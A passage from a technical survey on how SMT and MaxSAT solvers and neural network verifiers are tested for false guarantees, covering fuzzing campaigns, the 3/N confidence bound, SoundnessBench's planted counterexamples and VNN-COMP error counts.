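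The same three researchers published an even simpler method that year. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, replaced one operator in a formula with another that takes the same types of argument, such as ">" with "=". This can change the answer, so their 212-line program, OpFuzz, runs two solvers and looks for disagreement. One of the altered formulas was

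2a/a = a/a = 1

The formula's only solution is a = 0, because the standard for SMT solvers lets division by zero take any value, while 2a/a is 2 for every other a. Z3 incorrectly returned "unsat". In an explainer, that mistake could produce a false guarantee.

When one solver returns "sat" and another returns "unsat" for the same formula, testers can often work out which is wrong by substituting the first solver's solution into the formula. If the solution satisfies the formula, the "unsat" answer is wrong. If it doesn't, the first solver has produced an "invalid model" (a model is a solution). For example, CVC4 returned a = −3/2 and b = −1/2 for a·b = 1, but their product is 3/4.

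Comparing two solvers' answers doesn't reveal a bug when both make the same mistake. YinYang produced a formula about text strings that was unsatisfiable by construction, and both Z3 and CVC4 returned "sat". OpFuzz, which relies on comparison, would have missed the error. YinYang's own oracle isn't fully independent of the solvers it tests, because the researchers used Z3 to sort their 75,097 starting formulas into satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones and CVC4 to cross-check the result.

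A formula that triggers a bug is usually too large for a developer to understand. Delta debugging shrinks it automatically by removing half of the clauses and rerunning the solver. If the solver still fails, the clauses stay out. Otherwise, the program restores them and tries the other half, then quarters, and so on down to single clauses. The result is usually small enough to read, though it need not be the smallest failing formula, since removing clauses in a different order might have produced a smaller one. The technique also works for the mixed-integer solvers often used on neural networks. According to *MIP-DD* (2025), a tool of this type contributed to 24 of 51 documented bug fixes in SCIP, an open-source solver.

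### What the campaigns on Z3 and CVC4 found

In four months of 2019, YinYang generated about 800 million formulas and found 45 bugs that the developers confirmed. OpFuzz ran for a year, to September 2020, and found 819. Before these campaigns, the public bug trackers listed fewer than 150 wrong-answer bugs for Z3 in over three years and fewer than 50 for CVC4 in over eight. Nearly all of these had surfaced in programs that use the solvers.

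Later tools found more bugs. In *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers*, Park, Winterer and colleagues (2021) used a fuzzer that generates new expressions as well as swapping operators, and developers confirmed 189 bugs. The fuzzer found 18 wrong-answer bugs in CVC4's default mode, 7 of which had been there for two years. In *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, Winterer (2024) reported a total of 1,825 bugs found in the two solvers over five years, including 483 wrong-answer bugs, of which developers had fixed 349.

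Language models were first used in this work to write whole formulas, about half of which were invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead used GPT-4 to write generators, which are Python programs that produce random conditions. For each data type, GPT-4 read the documentation, summarised the grammar and wrote a generator. The tool then ran each generator for 20 samples and sent any error messages back to GPT-4, for up to ten rounds of correction. After that, the fuzzer no longer needed the language model. It took formulas that had triggered bugs in the past and replaced some of their conditions with newly generated ones.

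Testing Z3 and cvc5 on about ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, 43 of which developers confirmed. Eleven bugs involved new or solver-specific features that earlier fuzzers could not reach. Three bugs had been in Z3 for more than six years, but most were recent. One developer recognised a mistake from their last patch.

| Campaign | Bugs | Wrong "sat" or "unsat" | Invalid model | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
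| Winterer and colleagues, fusion | 45 confirmed | 29 | no separate count | 12 |
| Winterer and colleagues, operator changes | 819 confirmed | 184 | 102 | 501 |
| Sun and colleagues | 45 reported | 4 | 6 | 35 |

(The remaining bugs in the first two rows are slow runs and other misbehaviour.)

These columns differ greatly in importance for a user of explanations. A crash is visible and yields no explanation, as long as the explainer doesn't treat a missing answer as "unsat". An invalid model does harm if the explainer shows it to the user as a way to change the prediction. Wrong answers matter most, but only a false "unsat" can make a set look sufficient when it isn't, and the researchers count both false "sat" and false "unsat" answers as "soundness bugs". So 184 is an upper limit on the number of wrong-answer bugs OpFuzz found that could have produced a false guarantee.

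The number of bugs also varied with the type of formula. By the researchers' count, 61 of the 184 bugs were in logics for text strings, which explainers of trees and networks seldom need, and 18 were in logics for linear arithmetic, which these explainers do need. Some of this difference arose because the choice of starting formulas led OpFuzz to test some logics more often than others.

Wrong answers make up a much smaller share of the bugs in the 2025 campaign than in the first one. The solvers may have improved. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, ran the same small formulas on successive versions and found signs that recent ones are more correct. But the two campaigns also used different methods. YinYang was designed to find wrong answers, while a generator for new and barely tested features will naturally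 find crashes.

### Five solvers agree on a wrong optimum

For MaxSAT, Tobias Paxian and Armin Biere reported in 2023 that all but one of the solvers they tested from the weighted track of the 2022 MaxSAT competition had failures. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (Paxian and Biere, 2026) extended the work to 43 solvers from three years of competitions. They ran seven generators for 100 hours each on every competition track they tested. They used a separate SAT solver to check whether the hard clauses had any solution, which exposes a false "unsat", and another program to compute the real cost of the solution each solver printed. They then compared each solver's cost with the best cost that any solver achieved.

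The worst failure in their classification is a solver that prints a valid solution, states its cost correctly and claims that it is optimal when a better one exists. One shrunken example has six variables and nine clauses:

| Clause | Weight if unsatisfied |
|---|---|
| x₁ or x₆ | hard |
| x₃ or x₅ | hard |
| x₄ | hard |
| x₂ or not x₃ | 3 |
| not x₁ | 2 |
| not x₂ or not x₃ | 2 |
| x₁ or x₄ | 1 |
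| x₃ or not x₅ or not x₆ | 1 |
| x₃ or not x₂ or not x₆ | 1 |

A cost of zero is impossible. It would require x₁ to be false, which forces x₆ to be true. If x₃ is true, the clauses "x₂ or not x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃" can't both hold. If x₃ is false, x₅ has to be true, and "x₃ or not x₅ or not x₆" fails. Setting x₄, x₅ and x₆ to true and the rest to false gives a cost of 1.

Five solvers, the top four from that year's competition and one that used Z3, reported 2 as the optimum. A sixth, EvalMaxSAT, found the solution with cost 1, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong answer. Three of the five passed the formula through SCIP first, and they gave the correct answer when the researchers switched SCIP off.

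In an explainer for boosted trees, this failure has the same effect as a false "unsat". The solver misses the best score the rival class can reach, so the explainer rules out a win for that class and drops a feature it should have kept.

The campaign found 219 failures, counting each type of failure once per solver. A bug in code that several solvers share can therefore be counted several times, and two bugs with the same symptom in one solver count once. Shrinking found some failures that the generators had missed, because every cut produces a new formula to test. On the 2022 track, 11 of the 61 failures were found only this way.

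Paxian and Biere turned the shrunken formulas into a test suite, and from 2024 the competition required solvers to pass it. Failures per solver fell from more than six in 2022 and 2023 to three in 2024. Less testing doesn't explain the drop, since each 2024 solver ran on more generated formulas than its 2023 counterpart. At least two teams had also used the fuzzer during development. This is the best evidence that fuzzing makes solvers more reliable as well as exposing their faults.

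### The 3/N bound

A solver that passes a random test campaign has earned some trust, and elementary probability can put a number on it. Suppose the solver fails on a fraction p of the formulas that a generator produces, and a tester draws N of them independently. The chance that all N tests pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ

As p grows, this chance falls. The tester wants the value of p at which a clean run becomes implausible, say at 5%:

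(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

Because −ln(1 − p) is never smaller than p, N × p is at most 2.996, so p is below 3/N. If the true failure rate were 3/N or more, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean the solver has a 95% probability of being good, because that probability would also depend on how good the tester thought the solver was beforehand.

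| Tests passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a fault that one formula in a million triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 3,333,333 | 0.005% |

An explanation for a model with 100 features needs 100 queries, and one false "unsat" is enough to make the explanation wrong. If each query has a failure rate below 1 in 3,333, the chance that at least one fails can still be as high as 3%. To bring the bound for the whole explanation down to 1 in 3,333, the tester needs a million clean tests instead of 10,000.

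In the competition data, the 2022 version of EvalMaxSAT was the only solver in its track with no failures, and it was tested on about 1.14 million generated formulas. By the bound, its rate of detectable failures on that mix of formulas was below about 1 in 380,000. The bound did not apply to the 2023 version, which was a different program and failed in five ways.

The statistical formula doesn't fit two common kinds of test. Passing the competition's fixed suite shows that the solver handles those formulas, but they are not a random sample because developers had them in advance. Fuzzers that alter existing formulas produce families of related tests. One OpFuzz experiment produced 300,000 runs from 1,000 starting formulas. A cautious tester would count these as 1,000 draws, because 300 variants of one formula may all miss the same bug.

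Testing soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate gets very low. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Under the 3/N bound, showing at most one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from a program's history of failures and repairs, and concluded that these do not remove the need for so much testing.

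Solvers are easier to test than aircraft controls because a small formula takes a fraction of a second to solve. YinYang averages 41.5 formulas per second on one thread, so three billion tests would take a little over two years, or a little over eight days on a hundred threads. But if a test fails and the developers repair the solver, the count starts again from zero.

### When users' formulas differ from the tests

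The 3/N bound holds for formulas from the tester's generator. A user's formulas come from an explainer's encoding of a trained model and can be very different. The smallest generator in the MaxSAT study produces formulas with 14 variables on average, while PyXAI's 100-tree credit card forest has 1,378. A bug that appears only in large formulas could affect every query on that forest without ever showing up in the tests.

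A MaxSAT solver can fail more often for a user than in random tests if the user's formulas have larger weights. Weights must be whole numbers, so an explainer for boosted trees has to multiply their fractional scores by a large factor, and a careless choice of factor can make the weights enormous. In the study's original generator, only one formula in 25 has a maximum weight above 2³² (about 4.3 billion). Suppose a solver has a bug that affects one in 1,000 formulas with weights this large and no others. The tester sees one failure in 25,000 tests, but a user whose formulas all have such weights sees one in 1,000. Such bugs are common, as 18 of the 45 failures in the 2024 solvers appeared only when the weights added up to more than 2⁶².

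More generally, if no kind of formula is more than k times as common among the user's formulas as among the tests, the user's failure rate is below 3k/N. Here k is 25. If the user's formulas include a kind that the generator never produces, k has no upper limit, and passing every test puts no bound on the failure rate. Testers can reduce this problem by running the explainer on models like the ones its users train and using the formulas it produces as tests.

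The difference can also help the user, because a solver with hundreds of known bugs may still be reliable for the narrow set of formulas that one explainer produces. For example, Z3 failed on the formula 2a/a = a/a = 1 because of division by zero, but encoding a decision tree does not require dividing by a variable.

Measuring how much of the solver's code the tests execute does little to show whether bugs remain. OpFuzz's 300,000 altered formulas executed 33.5% of the lines in Z3, compared with 33.2% for the unaltered ones. OpFuzz found hundreds of bugs by running almost the same lines with different values.

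### The oracle problem for explanations

Testing a whole explainer raises a harder form of the oracle problem. The tester needs to know whether a set of features that the explainer reports as sufficient is actually sufficient.

Random sampling can refute the claim. If 1,000 random inputs that share the fixed values all get the same prediction, the 3/N bound shows with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of such inputs. That may be enough for a user, but it is weaker than sufficiency, which allows no exceptions. More samples lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

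An exact check must determine whether any exception exists, which is the
query the explainer has already given its solver. The tester can give the same query to a different solver. If the second solver finds a counterexample, running the model on it will show whether it is a real exception. If the second solver also returns "unsat", their agreement is good evidence but not proof, as the five MaxSAT solvers showed. Both solvers may also have received the same faulty encoding.

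Researchers can get firmer answers by building test models with planted counterexamples, for which any guarantee must be false, or by using solvers that write a proof of each answer. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* also recommends such proofs as an aid to debugging.

A check that takes less computation uses the rule that any abductive explanation of a prediction must share a feature with any contrastive one. Suppose that, in the four-feature example, an explainer returns the abductive explanation {4} and the contrastive explanation {1,3}. These share no feature, so the tester knows without a solver that at least one is wrong. Changing features 1 and 3 gives the input (1,0,0,1), and running the model on it gives a different prediction even though feature 4 is unchanged, so {4} is wrong. Like sampling, this check can only find errors. If the explainer had instead returned the abductive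 explanation {3}, which is also wrong but shares a feature with {1,3}, the check would miss the error until the explainer produced {4} as a contrastive explanation.

### When testing can be exhaustive

If there are few enough inputs, a tester can try them all and needs no statistics. For a model with only yes-or-no features, each additional free feature doubles the work. At a million predictions per second, 20 free features take about one second, 30 take 18 minutes, 40 take 13 days and 50 take 36 years.

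Real-valued features rule this out for most models but not for decision trees. A tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so two thresholds divide a feature into three ranges, and the tree treats all values within a range the same. The iris tree in PyXAI's documentation has eight conditions on four features, so there are at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations of ranges. One input from each combination is enough to check any explanation of that tree exactly. For the credit card forest, with 14 features and 1,378 conditions, there could be as many as 10²⁸ combinations.

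A complete check settles whether one explanation of one model is sufficient, provided that the tester runs the original model rather than the explainer's encoding. The list of inputs must also be complete and exclude combinations that the specification rules out.

Small formulas solve the oracle problem for solvers as well, because a few lines of code can try every assignment and find the true optimum. A formula with 14 variables has 16,384 possible assignments, and the formula on which five solvers failed has only 64. A tester who uses only formulas of this size no longer has to rely on other solvers, but will miss bugs that appear only on larger formulas.

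A tester can also try every small formula instead of a random selection. Winterer and Su's tool, ET, lists formulas from a grammar in order of size and runs each one through the solvers. It found 102 bugs, and its failing inputs are already small and need no shrinking. Kjeldsmark, in *Expanding the Scope of Grammar-Based Enumerative Testing*, extended the approach, found six more bugs in SMT solvers and described the benefit as "bounded guarantees". The guarantee depends on how answers are checked. ET compares solvers with each other, so a complete run without a discrepancy would show that they agree on every formula up to a certain size, but they could still all give the same wrong answer on some formulas.

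The same approach would work for explainers. There are 16 ways to assign one of two classes to each combination of two yes-or-no features, so there are 256 forests made of two such trees. Explaining all four inputs for each forest takes 1,024 runs, and every answer is easy to check by trying all inputs. This test would have caught PyXAI's tie-breaking bug before release. A similar test on small boosted models would have missed the base-score bug if every model had a base score of 0.5, because the error has no effect at that value.

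## Neural network verifiers that report false guarantees

When the model is a neural network, an explainer usually sends its queries to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network has some property for every input in a given region. A typical property is that an image keeps its predicted class when each pixel changes by at most 5%. The verifier returns "verified" ("unsat" in solver terms) or a counterexample ("sat"), or it runs out of time. An explainer uses these results to check whether the prediction stays the same when some pixels are fixed and the rest vary, so a false "verified" leads to a false explanation.

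### How VeriX+ uses a verifier

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe VeriX+, an explainer of this type for image classifiers, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ guarantees that the prediction stays the same as long as the pixels in the explanation keep their values and every other pixel changes by no more than a small chosen amount (5% for handwritten digits, 1% for traffic signs).

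To decide whether it can drop a group of pixels, VeriX+ uses the verifier to check, one rival class at a time, whether that class can score higher than the predicted one. With ten digits, this takes up to nine queries per group. VeriX+ drops the group only if every answer is "unsat". It treats "unknown" like "sat" and keeps the pixels, which is the safe way to handle a timeout.

A false "unsat" can do more damage in VeriX+ than in the one-feature-at-a-time algorithm, because VeriX+ tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the test fails. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the first test frees 392 pixels at once. If the verifier wrongly returns "unsat" for that batch, the explanation loses half the image. VeriX+ uses batches to save time, and on one network for digits, batching and a better order of rival classes together cut the average time per explanation from 439 seconds to 46.

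Wu and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou for these queries. They used auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds on a network's outputs, only to choose the order in which VeriX+ tries the pixels, so a bug in the library could make an explanation longer but not false. A bug matters much more in other verifiers that use auto_LiRPA to produce their proofs, because it could make those proofs wrong.

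### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A verifier can't try every input in a region, so it computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for all those inputs. It works through the network layer by layer until it reaches the output, where it bounds the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus another class's score. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero, the predicted class scores higher than the other class for every input in the region.

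A small example network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero: a = max(x, 0) and b = max(2x − 1, 0). Its margin, a − b + 0.2, has a true minimum of 0.2, at both x = 0 and x = 1. Bound propagation gives a and b each a range of 0 to 1, so the margin is at least 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the margin is positive, because it combines the lowest a, which occurs only at x = 0, with the highest b, which occurs only at x = 1.

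Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each piece separately.

| Range of x | Lowest a | Highest b | Lower bound on margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.05 | split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 | proved |
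| 0.875 to 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.075 | proved |

The four proved pieces cover the whole range, so the verifier can answer "verified".

Modern verifiers need fewer splits because they bound each neuron with a linear function of the input instead of a single number. For x between 0.5 and 1, a is x and b is 2x − 1, so the margin is 1.2 − x, which is at least 0.2 without further splitting. These verifiers can also split on a neuron instead of an input, handling separately the cases where the neuron outputs zero and where it passes its value on. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

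A bound that is too loose only slows verification, but one that is too tight invalidates the guarantee, and a single mistake can cause this. Suppose z = x − y, with both x and y between 0 and 1. The lowest possible z is the lowest x minus the highest y, which is −1. A programmer who mistakenly subtracts the lowest y gets a lower bound of 0, but z is −1 when x = 0 and y = 1. If the margin is z + 0.5, the faulty verifier computes a lower bound of 0.5 and reports "verified", although the margin at that input is −0.5. A verifier must make the same choice between the lowest and highest value at every negative weight in a network.

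Branch and bound can also report a false guarantee if the program skips a piece of the input range. If the only counterexamples had x above 0.9, a program that skipped the range from 0.875 to 1 could prove the property on all the other pieces and report success.

Both errors look like improvements because a verifier with bounds that are too tight proves more properties in less time. Its developers will see nothing wrong until somebody finds a counterexample to one of its proofs.

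### Training networks to contain hidden counterexamples

The obvious way to get such counterexamples is to plant them, but a planted counterexample tests the code that builds proofs only if the verifier doesn't find it first. Most verifiers start with an adversarial attack, a quick search that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong prediction. If the attack succeeds, the verifier reports the counterexample and never runs the code that builds proofs.

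Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks that meet this condition. For each network they drew 20 random points, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, and randomly assigned each point one of two classes. Within the region around a point, each number could change by up to 0.2 for some networks and 0.5 for others. For ten of the points they picked a counterexample near a corner of the region, where every number changes by at least 98% of the allowed amount. They picked none for the other ten, so developers can't assume that "verified" is always the wrong answer.

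Training then had two conflicting goals. The network had to misclassify the ten chosen counterexamples, and it had to classify correctly whatever else an attack could find in any of the 20 regions. Zhou and colleagues made this work with two techniques:

- They stopped rewarding the network once the wrong class led by 0.01 at a counterexample. A bigger lead made the spot easier for attacks to find.
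- They trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds instead of only the newest, because repairing the newest one tended to undo earlier repairs.

The cap on the lead and a long record of past attacks were both necessary to hide the counterexamples. In trials on one design, an average of 5.8 to 10 counterexamples out of ten stayed hidden with the cap, and at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when only the attacks from the last one or ten rounds were kept.

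Finally, Zhou and colleagues attacked the finished networks much harder than a verifier would, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The benchmark contains those 206 instances and 260 ordinary ones, spread across 26 networks of nine designs. In the two networks where they measured it, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the counterexample, so the attacks had a very small region to find.

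This solves the oracle problem only for answers of "verified". Any such answer on the 206 instances is wrong, and the tester can tell without a second verifier.

### False claims by three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou (2023 and 2024 versions), with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Three of them reported false guarantees. The table gives counts instead of the published percentages because one of the 100% figures is based on a single instance.

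| Network | Planted instances | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, changes up to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, changes up to 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
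| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No tool made a false claim on the other 21 networks. Most are plain convolutional or fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, the kind that verifiers have handled longest. The errors involved less common components, where they occurred repeatedly. Marabou 2023 gave a wrong answer on 29 of the 30 planted instances in its three rows.

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. If a window two values wide moves two values at a time, the layer averages the first and second values, then the third and fourth. If it moves one value at a time, the second average is of the second and third values instead.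 The networks in the benchmark used a step different from the width, so the library computed bounds for the wrong layer, without any warning. PyXAI's base-score error was similar, because its calculation was also sound but applied to a slightly different model.

The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Huan Zhang, who co-authored the benchmark, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, so this was partly a team finding a fault in its own software.

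Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from the way it interacts with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but they have not identified the specific cause. The 2024 version made no false claims. This is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, because that version doesn't accept vision transformers and proved nothing on the tanh networks, even for the ordinary points. PyRAT's lack of false claims on average pooling is also weak evidence of correctness, because it proved none of the ordinary instances there.

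The results on ordinary instances also gave reason for suspicion, because Marabou 2023 claimed to verify every ordinary point on the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none. A year before SoundnessBench, Marabou had similarly reported 100% success on vision transformers in the 2023 verification competition. No other tool could refute those claims at the time, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

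### Bugs too small for the benchmark to catch

The networks in SoundnessBench are small because verifiers mostly time out on larger ones, and its counterexamples are hidden only from attacks that existed when Zhou and colleagues built it. A third limit appeared when they deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured how severe each bug had to be before it caused a false claim.

One bug shrank the input region and all the intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction. Shrinking the region by 3% already excludes the planted counterexamples, which lie in its outer 2%, but the first false claim appeared only at a fraction between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the tool. At smaller fractions, the verifier probably still couldn't finish a proof within 100 seconds, so it gave no answer that could be marked wrong.

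The other bug randomly dropped some of the pieces that branch and bound creates, and it caused a false claim only when the verifier lost between 38% and 45% of them. A rough calculation suggests that with smaller losses the search doesn't finish in time. If every split makes two pieces and the program loses 30% of them, the number of pieces still grows by a factor of 1.4 per round, so the search continues until time runs out. At 45% the factor is 1.1, close to the point where the search runs out of pieces and ends. A verifier that lost 1% of the pieces would pass this test, but it could falsely report "verified" on an easier network where it had time to finish.

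Explainers may well send the verifier such queries. The deletion algorithm keeps freeing features until the prediction can change, so some of its queries are bound to be close to the point where a counterexample first appears.

### A competition in which tools check one another

Most of the public evidence on verifiers' errors comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero.

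Under these rules, a tool gains on average from answering only if its chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16, because 15 correct answers offset one wrong one. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones in 2026, for a total of −3,270 points. However, the organisers count a negative total as zero, so once a tool's total on a benchmark has fallen to zero, further errors there do not lower its score.

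For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that claims a counterexample to prove it. They run the network on the input it submitted, and if the input violates the property, every tool that answered "verified" is wrong. The weakness of this rule is that a false "verified" goes unpenalised unless a competitor finds a counterexample, so an unsound tool can get full marks where its rivals are bad at finding them.

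SobolBox openly answers "verified" without proving the property. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and gives that answer if it finds no violation. The true extremes can lie beyond the ones it finds, so it can miss a violation, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it still got the maximum score on two benchmarks, with 79 "verified" answers that no tool refuted and that may all be true.

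In the 2025 competition results on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances, a verifier called NNV came first with 190 instances "verified", while α,β-CROWN verified 100 and found counterexamples for 29. Since 190 and 29 add up to 19 more than the 200 instances, the organisers must have credited the two tools with opposite answers on at least 19. When they rescored the competition with a tiny numerical tolerance for judging counterexamples, 19 of NNV's answers became wrong. If all 19 were on this benchmark, as the arithmetic suggests, NNV's score there would have fallen from 1,900 points to −1,140. These answers may have come from one of NNV's methods for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

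On the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances "verified" and won, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's answers, but the benchmark's creators had filtered out nearly all instances for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On CIFAR-100, ACT verified only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN verified 127. This is the same pattern as Marabou's in 2023. The transformer score doesn't show whether ACT's result is a breakthrough or a bug, and nothing here proves that its answers are wrong.

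ACT has a safeguard that more verifiers could use. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the observed values lie within the computed bounds. For the faulty bound on z = x − y, half of all random inputs have y greater than x and would expose the error, whereas a counterexample to the final property might be one input in billions. Errors in bounds are therefore easier to catch inside the network than at its output. Sampling is likely to miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs, and it can't detect pieces lost during the search.

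### Networks with answers known by construction

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose correct answers are known. It turns 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into neural networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution.

The networks have one hidden layer and two outputs. Such a translation can be illustrated with two variables and the four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", which no assignment satisfies all at once. Each clause gets one ReLU neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "x₁ or x₂", the neuron computes max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0). The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

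A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and these can make y₁ reach 1 even when the formula has no solution. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, for example, all four neurons output 0 and y₁ is 1. The second output, y₂, rules out such inputs. For each variable it adds max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so y₂ is 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and only true solutions of the formula meet both conditions.

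The formulas in SAT ReLU have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, so the correct answer is known even when the problem is hard for the verifier. Unlike SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU also tests for the opposite error, in which a verifier claims a counterexample where none exists. Its networks are artificial, with a single layer and only ReLU neurons, so a perfect result is not evidence that a verifier handles average pooling or transformers correctly.

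In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered correctly on all 100 formulas. CORA made one mistake, and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, made 14. ACT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only one of the 50 formulas without a solution. Under the current rules, a false "verified" is penalised only if a tool finds the solution, even on these formulas, where the answers are already known. The organisers list using such known answers as ground truth among their ideas for future competitions.

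### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The organisers publish how many wrong answers each tool gave in the main track. For 2025 they give two counts, one without the numerical tolerance and one with it.

| Tool | 2025 | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 | Benchmarks with errors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 | safeNLP 661, 16 others 294 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
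| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware detection 2, aircraft collision avoidance 1, control systems 1 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 | distribution shift 7, aircraft collision avoidance 3 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | image generation 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | none |
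| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | none |

In 2025, four of NeuralSAT's five errors were on CIFAR-100. One of CORA's two was on the control-systems benchmark, and one of SobolBox's 55 was on aircraft collision avoidance.

The true number of false guarantees could be lower or higher than the table suggests. The table's numbers include claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid, which would not make an explanation insufficient, and they leave out every false "verified" result that nobody refuted.

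Agate's 955 errors are the clearest example of the first problem. Its developer reported that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate received no credit for counterexamples on any benchmark. Most of its errors were probably invalid counterexamples.

For some other tools, the results limit what the errors could have been. Tools other than ACT settled all 186 instances of the collision-avoidance benchmark, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 have counterexamples. ACT found counterexamples for 46 of those 47, so at most one of its three errors there can be a false "verified". On distribution shift, ACT was right about all 64 properties that hold, so all seven of its errors concerned properties with counterexamples. Each was either a false "verified" or a failed attempt to present a counterexample.

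NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 to 94, although both reports list the same version of its code. If that listing is accurate, something outside the tool caused the increase. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie even slightly outside the permitted region. This would explain NeuralSAT's increase, as well as the rise in nnenum's errors on safeNLP from none to 54 that year.

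NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying. The 2026 competition used a new version of that benchmark with two networks and 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them. At least seven of NeuralSAT's errors were on those 45. α,β-CROWN also verified 14 of the other 15 instances, so it found a counterexample for nearly every instance that has one. Such a benchmark becomes outdated quickly, because once a verifier can find nearly all the planted counterexamples, they no longer show whether its proofs are sound.

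## Proofs about real numbers and models that run in floating point

A bug-free verifier can still report a false guarantee, because most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed models round after every operation.

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. As a result, the order of operations matters:

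(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

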